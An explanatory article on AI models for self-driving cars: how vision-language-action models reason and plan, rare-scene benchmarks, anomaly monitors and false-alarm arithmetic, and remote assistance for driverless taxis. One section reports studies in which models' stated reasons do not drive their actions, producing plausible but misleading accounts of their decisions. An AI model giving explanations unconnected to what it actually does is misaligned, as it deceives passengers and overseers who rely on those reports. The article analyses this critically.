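A vision-language-action model takes in images, can reason in words and outputs driving actions. Suppose a water main has burst and someone has put a barrier across the street. A cardboard sign taped to it reads "Closed, use Mill Lane" above an arrow pointing left. The model's training data include printed detour signs but nothing like this one.

The model first converts the camera images into lists of numbers that a language model can process alongside words. It also receives the car's recent motion and, in many designs, a navigation instruction, which in this case is to go straight. The language model learned from text and pictures unrelated to driving before engineers adapted it to cars, so it may be able to read the cardboard sign and connect "closed" with the barrier. It then generates a sentence such as "Turn left because the road ahead is closed."

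Next, the model produces a path. In AutoVLA, a research model, the network that generated the words also generates codes for short pieces of motion from a fixed list. Nvidia's Alpamayo models use a separate network, which starts with a random path and refines it using information from the language model. The car follows the beginning of the path, and the process repeats.

The model might misread the handwriting or give the navigation instruction more weight than the sign. It might also generate the right sentence but then a path that leads into the barrier.

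Companies report good results from models of this kind. Nvidia reports that Alpamayo-R1 generalises better to rare situations, and Waymo reports leading results in path planning for EMMA, a research model built on Google's Gemini. Tang, You and colleagues (2026) summarise both claims in *HERMES*, but object that EMMA and similar models concentrate on ordinary driving. In their own system, a large model writes notes about the hazards in each scene, and a smaller planner takes them into account. The large model wrote these notes in advance in their experiments, so the results don't show whether it could write them fast enough on the road.

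### Whether the stated reason drives the action

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether a model's written reasoning affects the path it plans. They had each of four models write its reasoning for a scene, edited the text, and had the model plan a new path from the edited text and the same images. One edit reversed the decision, so that a plan to nudge right around a lorry became a plan to nudge left. Because any change of wording might change the path slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase.

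Reversing the decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by an average of 0.64 m more than a paraphrase did. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 m, about five times as much. For AutoVLA, reversing the decision had an effect of 0.20 m on one dataset and 0.26 m on another, while deleting the text had an effect of 0.45 m and 0.67 m. AutoVLA's path therefore depended more on whether there was any text than on what the text meant. For a fourth model, ORION, reversing the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. These averages may understate the influence of the words, since even completely reversing a gentle nudge moves a path by only about a metre.

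Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each model's path went in the direction its unedited words gave. Alpamayo-1.5's path did in 71 of 155 scenes, which is no better than chance. The measure may partly explain this result, because it uses the side on which the path ends, and a car that nudges right on a road that bends left can still end up on the left. AutoVLA's path matched its words in 187 of 202 scenes. But reversing the words barely moved its path, so the words and the path most likely both follow from the same images and navigation instruction. A passenger who reads "Turn left because the road ahead is closed" therefore can't conclude that the car is turning for that reason.

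In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 7,285 questions about which things in a scene affect the car. At a junction, for example, the green light is the reason the car is moving, a pedestrian waiting by the crossing would matter if they stepped out, and a parked car on the hard shoulder is irrelevant. The best model answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Driving models scored between 2 and 34 percentage points below the general-purpose models that share their language component, so training on driving had apparently reduced their general understanding. Models that answered better did not produce more accurate paths, although a moderate correlation could easily be missed with so few models. The answer key depended on scene descriptions drafted by another AI model, and human reviewers had to edit 46 per cent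 of them.

The training data may explain why a model's stated reasons can fail to match its actions. A recording shows what a driver did but not why. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) therefore prompts several vision-language models for reasons that would fit the recorded movement and keeps the one on which they agree best. A model trained on these reasons learns to produce plausible explanations for actions that someone had already taken.

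Training on written explanations can improve driving. For *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 20,000 20-second clips of difficult driving in several American cities from the logs of the driverless-car company Motional. An AI model that could see what the car did next wrote explanations, and people checked them. Huang and colleagues then trained the same planner with and without the explanations. It scored 73.1 with them and 65.0 without them, on a scale from 0 to 100 that covers collisions, staying on the road, progress, comfort and similarity to the recorded drive. The planner improved even though it generated no words during the test.

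Generating explanations while driving brought no further gain. The version that generated them scored 70.2, against 70.9 for a comparable version that didn't, and took 1.7 seconds per decision instead of 0.2. At 50 km per hour, a car travels 24 m in 1.7 seconds. Learning from explanations seems to help a model identify what matters in a scene, even if it doesn't generate any while driving. But the test was open-loop, so it can't show whether the planner would recover from its own mistakes.

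### World models

Recordings will never contain enough burst water mains, so engineers also generate rare events. A world model is a learned simulator that generates how a driving scene could unfold. Engineers train it on recorded drives to predict the next observation $o_{t+1}$ from the earlier ones and the car's latest action $a_t$:

$$p(o_{t+1} \mid o_1, \dots, o_t, a_t).$$

By repeatedly predicting the next image, a world model produces a video of a drive that never took place. Because each new image depends on what the car has just done, engineers can use the model for closed-loop tests. They can also use it to generate a rare event, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, let a driving model respond, and adjust the driving model according to the outcome. Unlike imitation, this lets the driving model practise recovering from its own errors. Tang and colleagues name GAIA-1, from the British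 company Wayve, among the world models that can produce rare hazards on request.

A world model can combine things it has seen, such as a mattress and a motorway, but it has little basis for simulating events unlike anything in its data. If its recordings contain no floods, it might generate realistic water but show a car driving through half a metre of it as if it were a puddle. A driving model trained in that simulation would learn that floods are safe. Tests in the simulator have the same weakness, especially if engineers use the same recordings for the simulator and the driving model, because a hazard missing from both will not cause a failure.

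In *VILTA*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise scenario generators that learn from existing data. They tried to get more variety by using a general vision-language model while a driving model trained in CARLA, a widely used simulator with hand-built towns. The vision-language model edited a nearby vehicle's planned path to make it more dangerous. In one town not used for training, the resulting driver crashed in 13 per cent of difficult drives, compared with 37 and 50 per cent for two earlier methods. In another, the figures were 40, 50 and 47 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance over three training runs. A fixed table also assigned the other vehicle one of six manoeuvres, such as braking suddenly or cutting in, so the designers had anticipated the kind of danger and the vision-language model supplied only the details.

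### Rare scenes from real roads

Waymo has published a collection of rare driving scenes for other researchers to use. To find them, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched the company's driving logs with rules and an AI model. In one check on 6.4 million miles of driving, the search picked out about 0.1 per cent of the distance, and human reviewers kept 30 per cent of that. By Waymo's count, such scenes therefore make up about 0.03 per cent of driving, or about three miles a year for someone who drives 10,000.

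The collection has 4,021 segments, with scenes such as roadworks, animals, furniture on the road and a falling scooter. Several responses to such a scene may be reasonable, so distance from the recorded path is a poor way to score a model. Xu and colleagues therefore had experts rate three possible paths for a critical moment in each segment from 0 to 10, and they score a model by how closely its path matches the ones the experts preferred. The test is open-loop, meaning that the model's path does not affect what happens next in the scene.

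A planner can score well on this test and still drive dangerously. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) present FluidTest, which checks whether a planner's path adds a threat that the expert's path avoided. They defined 32 kinds of threat from California's driver handbook and applied the method to 151 Waymo scenes. The planner Poutine added at least one threat in 65 per cent of the scenes and another planner, RAP, did so in 51 per cent, even though Poutine's paths were closer to the expert's on average. Among the paths with the highest expert-based scores, 40 per cent still added a threat.

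A threat in this sense is much milder than a crash. Sun and colleagues asked people to mark every plausible danger, including poor driving quality, which was the most common problem. Threats in the collision category appeared in 17 per cent of Poutine's scenes and 9 per cent of RAP's. Labelling also takes judgement. Three members of the research team agreed with one another fairly well, but two outsiders were less consistent. The method is also open-loop, meaning the models' planned driving is never carried out, so nobody knows how many of these threats would have led to an accident.

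Rare scenes are also different from missing ones. Waymo provides 2,037 of its segments for training, and Huang and colleagues' planner trained on 17,000 clips selected in the same way as its test clips, so scenes of this kind are not strictly missing from training. Tests on these datasets mainly measure whether a model can learn from a few examples of something unusual.

Huang and colleagues came closer to testing situations missing from training by training a version of their planner only on NAVSIM, an older collection of mostly routine driving. It scored 52.6 on their difficult clips, 12 points below the version trained on similar clips. Alpamayo-1.5, which they tested without training it on their data, scored 50.5, the lowest of the ten models and variants they compared. Some of the gap probably comes from different cameras and camera positions, not just from unfamiliar situations.

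### Familiar and altered routes

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, ran a closed-loop test that isolates novelty much better. They built 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. The two routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA situation and the other an altered version, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or a familiar car parked at an odd angle. Nobody may use the altered routes for training. All seven learned models they tested completed fewer of them successfully:

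| Model | What it receives | Familiar routes | Altered routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | exact positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| SimLingo | one camera | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | cameras and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| Orion | six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| TCP | one camera | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| UniAD | six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% |
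| Hand-written rules | exact positions from the simulator | 97.0% | 95.3% |

On average, the learned models lost 22.8 per cent of their success rate. SimLingo and Orion both include a language model, but Orion lost the smallest share of its success and SimLingo nearly the largest. General knowledge from text therefore did not consistently limit the loss.

The failures suggest that the models had learned cues specific to CARLA. PlanT 2.0 had a perfect score at one kind of roadworks but fell to zero when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign, although it was given the exact position of every object. When a wall printed with a photograph of a road blocked the street, the four strongest models fell from near-perfect scores to zero, including TransFuser++, even though it has lidar. SimLingo hit pedestrians walking along the lane in 87 per cent of cases, and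 its text often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

The models coped better when they only had to slow down for something ahead. On those routes, the four strongest models' combined score fell by 7 per cent. It fell by 34 per cent when they had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 54 per cent when they needed behaviour that was rare in their training, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. Animals with long, human-like legs, such as deer, were more likely to trigger the right response than pigs or crocodiles, so some of what the models had learned about pedestrians carried over to animals.

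These research models were trained on the limited set of objects and situations in one simulator, while companies train theirs on far more variety. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that the percentages apply to real roads. Neither this test nor the open-loop ones included the software that Waymo, Wayve or Tesla runs in its cars. The results are still good evidence that a model can drive well on familiar routes without having learned to avoid solid objects.

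### A recovery layer around a fixed model

*AutoAgent0* leaves the driving model unchanged and adds software that checks and corrects it. A separate detector looks for objects the model may have missed, and a rule-based checker rejects paths that would, for example, hit something or leave the road. If it rejects them all, a general vision-language model (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in the main experiments) chooses a manoeuvre from a small library that includes braking, creeping forward, passing an obstacle and reversing. Ordinary software then calculates the path, and the checker either accepts it or returns the reasons for rejecting it for another attempt.

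In closed-loop tests on Fail2Drive's altered routes, this raised the success rate of a model called SparseDriveV2 from 52.7 to 81.0 per cent. UniAD rose from 27.6 to 69.0 per cent, and BridgeDrive, the strongest of the three, from 75.0 to 85.3. Adding the parts one at a time to SparseDriveV2 shows where the gain came from, averaged over familiar and altered routes:

| Version | Success rate | Collisions per route |
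|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the rule-based checker | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better detection as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| Same, with perfect information about the scene | 90.3% | 0.110 |

Rejecting bad paths prevented most collisions but left the car with no good alternative, so it completed slightly fewer routes. The recovery manoeuvres got it moving again but led to some extra collisions. A version that only braked to keep the distances set by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety also completed fewer routes than the driving model alone.

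The comparison favours the new layer because it has lidar as well as cameras, while SparseDriveV2 and UniAD use only cameras. The researchers also trained extra detectors for pedestrians and stationary obstacles, two of the main hazards on these routes. People wrote the library of manoeuvres, and a car may need one that isn't in it. Each recovery decision takes seconds, which is acceptable when a car is stuck behind a barrier but far too slow when a child runs into the road. The layer also raised SparseDriveV2's score on NavSafe-∞, a more realistic-looking closed-loop simulator, from 48.8 to 63.6 per cent, but made the ride less comfortable.

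### Does full driving need general intelligence?

Some people think these failures will continue until cars can reason about anything a person can. The forum post *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?* asks whether driving anywhere without supervision requires artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Its examples include sinkholes, landslides, people who box the car in, and thieves dressed as road workers. The argument can be set out in four steps:

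1. A car that drives everywhere will meet situations for which neither its rules nor its training prepared it.
2. Human drivers handle such situations by general reasoning.
3. No narrower ability would work as well.
4. A car that is as good as a person in these situations therefore needs general reasoning.

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* that reasoning is replacing perception as the main obstacle, and that full autonomy requires a car to emulate a human driver's understanding of social conventions and other people's intentions. When a ball rolls into the street, for example, the car should infer that a child may follow. They want reasoning by large language models to become the core of the system, but they acknowledge an unresolved conflict between the models' slow deliberation and the need to control the car within milliseconds.

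Yu and colleagues say that cars still largely lack this social understanding, and that the lack prevents even level 4, at which a car drives itself within a limited domain. Waymo's driverless taxis already do that, which counts against this part of their view. The taxis avoid the first step of the argument to some extent, because Waymo chooses where they drive and a person can respond to their requests for help. That person supplies some of the general intelligence from outside the car, much as in the shared arrangement that Sifakis and Harel favour.

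The second step is only partly true of human drivers. At 50 km per hour, a driver who sees a ball 20 m ahead reaches it in 1.4 seconds, which leaves no time to reason that a child may follow it. Drivers brake because they have learned to, often from an instructor, and a car can learn the same response. The drivers who escaped the tsunami may not have needed general reasoning either, if they followed a simple rule or copied the cars ahead. People do reason when they have time. A driver who stops at the cardboard sign can read it, guess that Mill Lane is the narrow street on the left, and wonder whether a prankster put it there. But a car that has stopped safely also has time to run a slow model or ask a person.

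Many of the forum post's examples don't require general intelligence. A car can avoid a sinkhole if it detects that the road surface is missing, and a convincing fake road worker would fool many human drivers too. Fail2Drive's hand-written planner succeeded on 95.3 per cent of the altered routes without general intelligence. However, it received exact positions from the simulator, and Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover these particular situations. The result shows that simple rules are enough once somebody has anticipated the problem, but it doesn't show that a car could handle unanticipated problems this way.

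*AutoAgent0* offers some evidence on the third step. Replacing Opus 5 with a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, lowered the success rate and increased collisions, because the smaller model more often described things that weren't there. Broader ability therefore helped the car recover. But even with the smaller model, the system did better than it did without recovery manoeuvres, and giving it perfect information about the scene raised its success rate by a further 7 points without changing its reasoning. In the situations tested, a car needed better perception and only enough flexible reasoning to choose among a handful of manoeuvres.

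## Can a car tell that it does not understand a scene?

A slow reasoning model or a remote assistant can help with a strange scene only if the car detects that it needs help. Engineers try to detect this with a monitor, which is software that runs alongside the driving software and raises an alarm when a scene looks unfamiliar. The car might then slow down, stop or ask a person.

A Tesla using driver assistance once came up behind a lorry carrying traffic lights that were switched off. The car's screen showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car, and the system disengaged. The software had correctly identified the traffic lights, but they did not apply to the car. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) calls such scenes semantic anomalies, meaning odd combinations of familiar things.

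### Why a classifier can be confident and wrong

An object the software has never seen causes a simpler problem. A classifier computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class on its list and usually converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the classifier has to divide all its confidence among the classes it has. Suppose its only classes are lorries, cars and pedestrians, and an elephant walks onto the road. If the raw scores are 5, 1 and 0, the classifier labels the elephant a lorry with 98 per cent confidence. Scores of −5, −9 and −10 would give the same 98 per cent, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. Low scores for every class could show that the elephant matches none of them well, but that information is lost.

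The simplest detector raises an alarm when the highest probability is low, so it would miss this elephant. Some newer methods use the raw scores instead. Others train the classifier on street scenes with objects pasted in from other image collections, so that it learns to give low confidence to things outside its list. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) describes both approaches. Neither would necessarily help with the lorry, because the classifier is right to be highly confident that a traffic light is a traffic light.

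### Disagreement among several models

Engineers can also train several models on the same task, with different starting values or different samples of the data. The models should agree where the training data determine the answer, but may disagree elsewhere.

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, applied this to driving in an influential form. Each model $k$ estimates how likely an expert driver would be to follow a path $y$ after seeing the scene $x$. The monitor computes the variance of the logarithms of these estimates:

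$$u(y) = \operatorname{Var}_k\left[\log q_k(y \mid x)\right].$$

If three models give a path scores of −0.9, −1.0 and −1.1, the variance is about 0.007. If the scores are −1, −4 and −7, the variance is 6. With any threshold between those two variances, the monitor would raise an alarm only in the second case.

Filos and colleagues trained their models in one town in the CARLA simulator and tested them on roads unlike any in that town. Their planner chose the path whose lowest score from any model was highest, so a high score from one model could not outweigh a very low score from another. It completed 87 per cent of runs with unusual turns, compared with 74 per cent for a similar planner that used a single model. On roundabouts the figures were 42 and 20 per cent. They also collected 50 crashes for each method and checked whether the uncertainty four seconds before impact gave useful warning.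 Disagreement among the models did, but the single model's estimate of how likely its path was did not.

The experiment showed that a car can sometimes detect trouble in time to act, although the planner still failed on most roundabouts. A roundabout is a favourable test, because a model trained only on ordinary junctions has learned little about how to plan a path around one. But every model might have learned from similar recordings that drivers stop for traffic lights, so behind the lorry they could all plan to brake, and the variance between their plans would be close to zero.

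### Distance and reconstruction

A monitor can instead measure how far a scene is from the training data. A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers $z$, called features. If ordinary scenes have average features $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the features vary together, the Mahalanobis distance is

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}.$$

With a single feature, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several, it also accounts for features that normally rise and fall together, so a scene can be far from the average even if each feature has an ordinary value. In principle, this could flag the lorry scene as unusual, but the features often come from a network trained to find objects, and they may contain little about whether a traffic light is fixed to a pole or tied to a lorry.

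Another way to detect an unfamiliar scene is to test how well a network called an autoencoder can reconstruct it. The autoencoder compresses an image $x$ into a short code and then rebuilds it as $\hat{x}$. Engineers train it on ordinary scenes, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, and the monitor raises an alarm when the error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$ is large. But an autoencoder that has seen many lorries and many traffic lights may rebuild both well enough to raise no alarm, even when they appear in an unfamiliar combination.

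Elhafsi and colleagues tested reconstruction on a simulated robot arm that put coloured blocks into bowls. They added either a harmless object, which looked nothing like the blocks and bowls, or a misleading one, which resembled a block or bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head. The autoencoder flagged 51 per cent of the scenes with a misleading object and 24 per cent of those with a harmless one. A language model given a description of the scene flagged 86 per cent and 16 per cent respectively.

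### Asking a language model

Elhafsi and colleagues had an object detector describe each camera image in phrases such as "a traffic light on a truck". A language model then assessed whether each object was common on the road, whether it could affect the car, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. The model did this twice per second of simulated driving.

They recreated the lorry in CARLA, along with billboards showing stop signs and strange objects such as an elephant or a boat. They compared the language model with Mahalanobis distance and with SCOD, which estimates how much a single model's output could change if its internal numbers took other values that fit the training data about as well.

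| Monitor | Lorry with traffic lights | Stop sign on a billboard | Strange object | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 84% | 94% | 100% | 22% |
| SCOD | 63% | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 47% | 31% | 67% | 21% |

The scoring inflates the detection rates. A monitor was credited with catching an anomaly if it raised an alarm at any point while the anomaly was in view, but the false-alarm rate counts every check separately. If a lorry stays in view for five seconds, a monitor that raised alarms at random on 22 per cent of checks would catch it 92 per cent of the time. The language model still did better than chance, since Mahalanobis distance raised nearly as many false alarms and caught only 48 per cent of the anomalies overall. SCOD's result for the lorry is also less impressive than it looks, because the lorry was a simulated Tesla Cybertruck that the perception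 software often failed to detect, so the vehicle itself was unfamiliar.

Many of the language model's mistakes began with the object detector, which sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. When given perfect descriptions, the language model caught all 50 anomalies and its false alarms fell to 8 per cent. It also made mistakes of its own, and in two examples changing the order of the objects in the description reversed its classification. The language model caught only 9 per cent of the object detector's errors, while SCOD caught 80 per cent at a similar rate of false alarms. A car would therefore need both kinds of monitor.

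Speed is another obstacle. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 took an average of 19 seconds to reason about a scene over a network connection. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels 211 m in that time. Newer models may be faster. To avoid most of the wait, Sinha and colleagues built a monitor that uses a smaller language model to turn each scene description into a list of numbers, then compares it with the lists for past drives. If even the most similar past scenes are not similar enough, the monitor raises an alarm, and only then does a slower model reason about the danger. The fast check takes about a third of a second. On driving scenes from the earlier study, it caught 95 per cent of anomalies with 5 per cent false alarms, although it too received perfect descriptions.

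*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (Loukas, Bassir and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on 12 scenes in which real automated cars had failed. One scene showed a lorry carrying inactive traffic lights, which the models called an anomaly with stated confidence ranging from 18 to 85 per cent. This is weak evidence that they could detect an unanticipated scene, because the researchers had already added the phrase "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights" to the object detector's vocabulary. The test also included no ordinary scenes, so a model that called everything an anomaly would have had a perfect record.

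*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking whether a driving model's path matches the manoeuvre it has just described. This could expose some confused decisions, but a model that writes "stop for the traffic lights" and then brakes behind the lorry would pass the check.

### Recent results on unknown objects

Detectors for unknown objects have improved considerably. Researchers usually test a detector by setting it to find 95 per cent of the pixels belonging to unknown objects, then measuring the share of ordinary pixels it flags by mistake. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) lists results for RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 photographs of animals, rocks, debris and similar things on roads. The best method wrongly flags 2.1 per cent of ordinary pixels, while the paper's own method, which needs no extra training, flags 62 per cent. *Vision-Language Feature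 Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports 2.3 per cent for its method on a different set, made by pasting objects into street scenes. It also finds that older methods, which score pixels by confidence or Mahalanobis distance, do poorly on harder images.

An error rate of 2.1 per cent still amounts to about 19,000 pixels in a RoadAnomaly photograph. Software can ignore small scattered patches, so these errors wouldn't necessarily cause an alarm in every image. But the photographs were chosen because they contain something strange, so they can't show how often a detector would raise an alarm during an ordinary drive.

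These detectors also look for unknown objects rather than odd combinations of familiar ones. Yan and Elger's method outlines the road, finds gaps in it, and compares whatever fills each gap with descriptions of 19 familiar classes. If the match is good enough, it treats the object as ordinary. This removes false alarms caused by cars and pedestrians, but the method would probably treat the lorry and its traffic lights as ordinary too.

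### Seventy-two false alarms

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that a truly unfamiliar scene occurs every 5,000 miles. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is 200 hours, or 720,000 seconds, of driving. A detector that errs once in 10,000 seconds then gives

$$\frac{720{,}000}{10{,}000} = 72$$

false alarms for each unfamiliar scene. If it catches 95 per cent of those scenes, only $0.95/(0.95+72)$, or 1.3 per cent, of its alarms are genuine. For half of them to be genuine, it could err only about once in 210 hours.

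Published detectors are much further from this target. A monitor that checks the scene twice a second and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of checks would raise 72,000 in the same 5,000 miles. Many would be repeats, since a confusing shopfront stays in view for several seconds. If each false alarm lasted for 20 checks, there would still be 3,600 separate ones, or one every 1.4 miles. False alarms could be rarer on ordinary roads than in tests designed to be confusing, but they would have to be thousands of times rarer to meet the target.

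The frequency of unfamiliar scenes is uncertain too. *UniUGP* (2025), a paper from ByteDance, states that the kinds of events in Waymo's collection of rare scenes make up less than 0.003 per cent of daily driving. Waymo's own count implies a share ten times as large. If unfamiliar scenes were ten times rarer than in the example, the detector would give 720 false alarms for each unfamiliar scene.

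Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the monitor then misses more. These invented figures show the kind of choice they face:

| Threshold | Unfamiliar scenes missed | One false alarm every | False alarms per unfamiliar scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 1,000 seconds | 720 |
| Medium | 5% | 10,000 seconds | 72 |
| High | 40% | 100,000 seconds | 7.2 |

The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If every alarm makes the car stop, the medium setting is worthwhile only if a missed scene is on average at least 76 times as harmful as a needless stop. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that frequent emergency braking can itself lead to rear-end collisions. In *AutoAgent0*, which added checks and recovery manoeuvres to existing driving models, the car avoided some collisions by stopping but then found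 no acceptable way to continue. A milder response, such as slowing slightly, makes false alarms less harmful and allows a lower threshold.

A second check can also reduce false alarms. In one of Sinha and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 judged whether anomalies met by an imaginary air taxi were dangerous. It identified 89 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the harmless ones. A second check for cars that performed equally well would reduce the 72 false alarms to about 7 and keep 89 per cent of the genuine alarms, if its errors were unrelated to the detector's. The errors may well be related, though, because both checks could rely on the same mistaken description.

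Waiting for later frames to confirm an alarm is simpler. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) points out that an anomaly in one video frame usually appears in the next, so a monitor can ignore alarms that disappear immediately. This removes brief false alarms, but not those caused by a shadow that looks like a hole in every frame.

A planner can also use uncertainty without a separate alarm. *SUPER-AD* (2025) estimates the uncertainty at each point of an overhead map and uses it to guide the car's path, so the car doesn't have to treat every uncertain area as impassable. This avoids a single threshold for stopping but still relies on good estimates. According to the survey, uncertainty estimates can become unreliable under distribution shift, when the car most needs them.

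### Unfamiliar scenes and dangerous ones

Most unfamiliar scenes are harmless, but the calculation so far treats every one as worth an alarm. If 1 in 50 is dangerous, then for each dangerous scene the medium setting gives 3,600 false alarms, plus about 47 alarms for unfamiliar but harmless scenes.

Some monitors raise alarms for novelty that has nothing to do with driving. Sinha and colleagues tested a version of their fast check that worked directly from images. It wrongly flagged 5 per cent of ordinary scenes when its record of past drives included the same routes, and 57 per cent when it didn't. Unfamiliar buildings and scenery presumably caused most of those alarms. If a company expanded to a new city with such a monitor, its cars would raise alarms on ordinary streets. In an experiment with a real drone, a keyboard on the ground triggered the fast check, and the slower model correctly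 let the drone land as planned.

Familiar scenes can also be dangerous. A child running out from behind a parked van may resemble many training examples, so a novelty detector may not flag it. The car has to handle that with ordinary prediction and braking.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, therefore measure danger and novelty separately. A world model predicts what will happen over the next few steps. "Fear" combines the predicted chance of a safety violation, $\hat{c}$, with the model's uncertainty, $\hat{\sigma}$, while "curiosity" is the difference between the predicted next state and the one that occurs:

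$$F = \beta\hat{c} + (1-\beta)\hat{\sigma}, \qquad C = \lVert \hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert.$$

The car hands control to an expert, which may be a person or another program, when $F$ exceeds a threshold. High curiosity lowers the threshold. Suppose the threshold can vary between 0.2 and 0.6, and $F$ is 0.3. On a familiar road, with the threshold near 0.6, the car continues. If recent predictions have been poor and the threshold has dropped to 0.24, the car hands over control. The lorry might trigger a handover if the world model predicted that the traffic lights would stay beside the road but they moved along it.

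Hu and colleagues report fewer safety violations in simulated driving and in tests with a small ground robot. However, their measure of uncertainty has a weakness: it averages the uncertainty of several models' predictions without measuring how much those predictions differ. If one model assigns a high probability to the lights staying still and another assigns a high probability to them moving, the average uncertainty is low.

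Whether a scene is dangerous also depends on the car's software. The lorry is harmless to a driver who ignores its cargo. In Elhafsi and colleagues' simulations, it was dangerous because the car stopped for the lights it was carrying, in places such as a motorway or the middle of a junction. A useful monitor would have to predict which scenes this particular software will mishandle, and these may not be the ones that seem odd to a person. In the robot arm tests, the language model was good at spotting misleading objects, but its alarms gave no useful warning of when the robot would fail. When a misleading object was on the table, it raised an alarm in 83 per cent of the attempts that failed and 90 per cent of those that succeeded. For the autoencoder, the figures were 51 and 50 per cent.

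## What does a driverless car do when it cannot decide?

A monitor that detects a confusing scene helps only if the car can then do something safe. Suppose a driverless taxi reaches the barrier by the burst water main, and its software can't interpret the cardboard sign. The car can slow down to gain time. It can send a question to remote assistance, staff elsewhere who answer a car's questions or suggest a path but don't steer it continuously. If no useful answer comes, it can pull over, or stop in its lane if there is nowhere to pull over. It then waits for staff to arrive and drive or tow it away.

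In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026) and the six others described variations of the same procedure. Motional's cars come to a controlled stop and send the remote centre a description of the situation with a proposed plan. If the staff can't solve the problem, the car stays stopped and Motional may send people to it. If nobody answers, Aurora's driverless lorries carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. If Waymo's cars lose the connection, they keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over.

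The sequence should end in what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state for a car that cannot continue its trip. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith objects that the industry's standard definition sets no minimum standard, so almost any stop might qualify. In his view, a car that waits for help in an active traffic lane, where a human driver would not, may not qualify as level 4. He would call it level 3, at which a car depends on a person to take over when it can't cope.

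### How a question reaches a person

Waymo's letter to Markey explains the exchange in the most detail. The car's software sends a request when a scene is ambiguous, sometimes even when it could confidently carry on. A dispatch system passes the request to an available agent trained in that kind of question. The agent answers it or suggests a path, and the software checks the suggestion against the latest sensor readings before following, delaying or rejecting it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path. After responding, the agent returns to a general pool, and the next request may come from a car in another city.

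Waymo reports that its agents take "a matter of seconds" on average to answer a car's request for help. A car at 25 miles per hour covers 56 m in five seconds, so no agent can prevent an imminent collision, and Waymo doesn't ask its agents to try. While it waits, the car must be safe without the answer, either by stopping or by handling whatever happens. According to Waymo, the software resolves the vast majority of these requests before an agent replies.

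All seven companies told Senator Markey that their cars would ignore unsafe advice. A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because its software detects cyclists. But if it asks a remote agent whether a school bus has its stop signals on, its own reading is uncertain, and it may have no better information to check the answer against. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on the inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, raises this objection, citing the Waymo taxi that passed a school bus after an agent gave it wrong information.

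Most remote staff can't drive the cars. Only Tesla lets its staff take direct control, as a last resort and at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but says nobody has used it outside training.

### What the companies disclose

The letters and the inquiry's follow-up questions produced these figures:

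| Company | Delay in one direction | Where the staff are |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds from US centres, 250 from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines |
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst | Michigan |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from car to agent, 80 back | Nevada |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | United States |
| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst | United States |
| Tesla | undisclosed | Texas, California |
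| Aurora | undisclosed | Texas, Pennsylvania |

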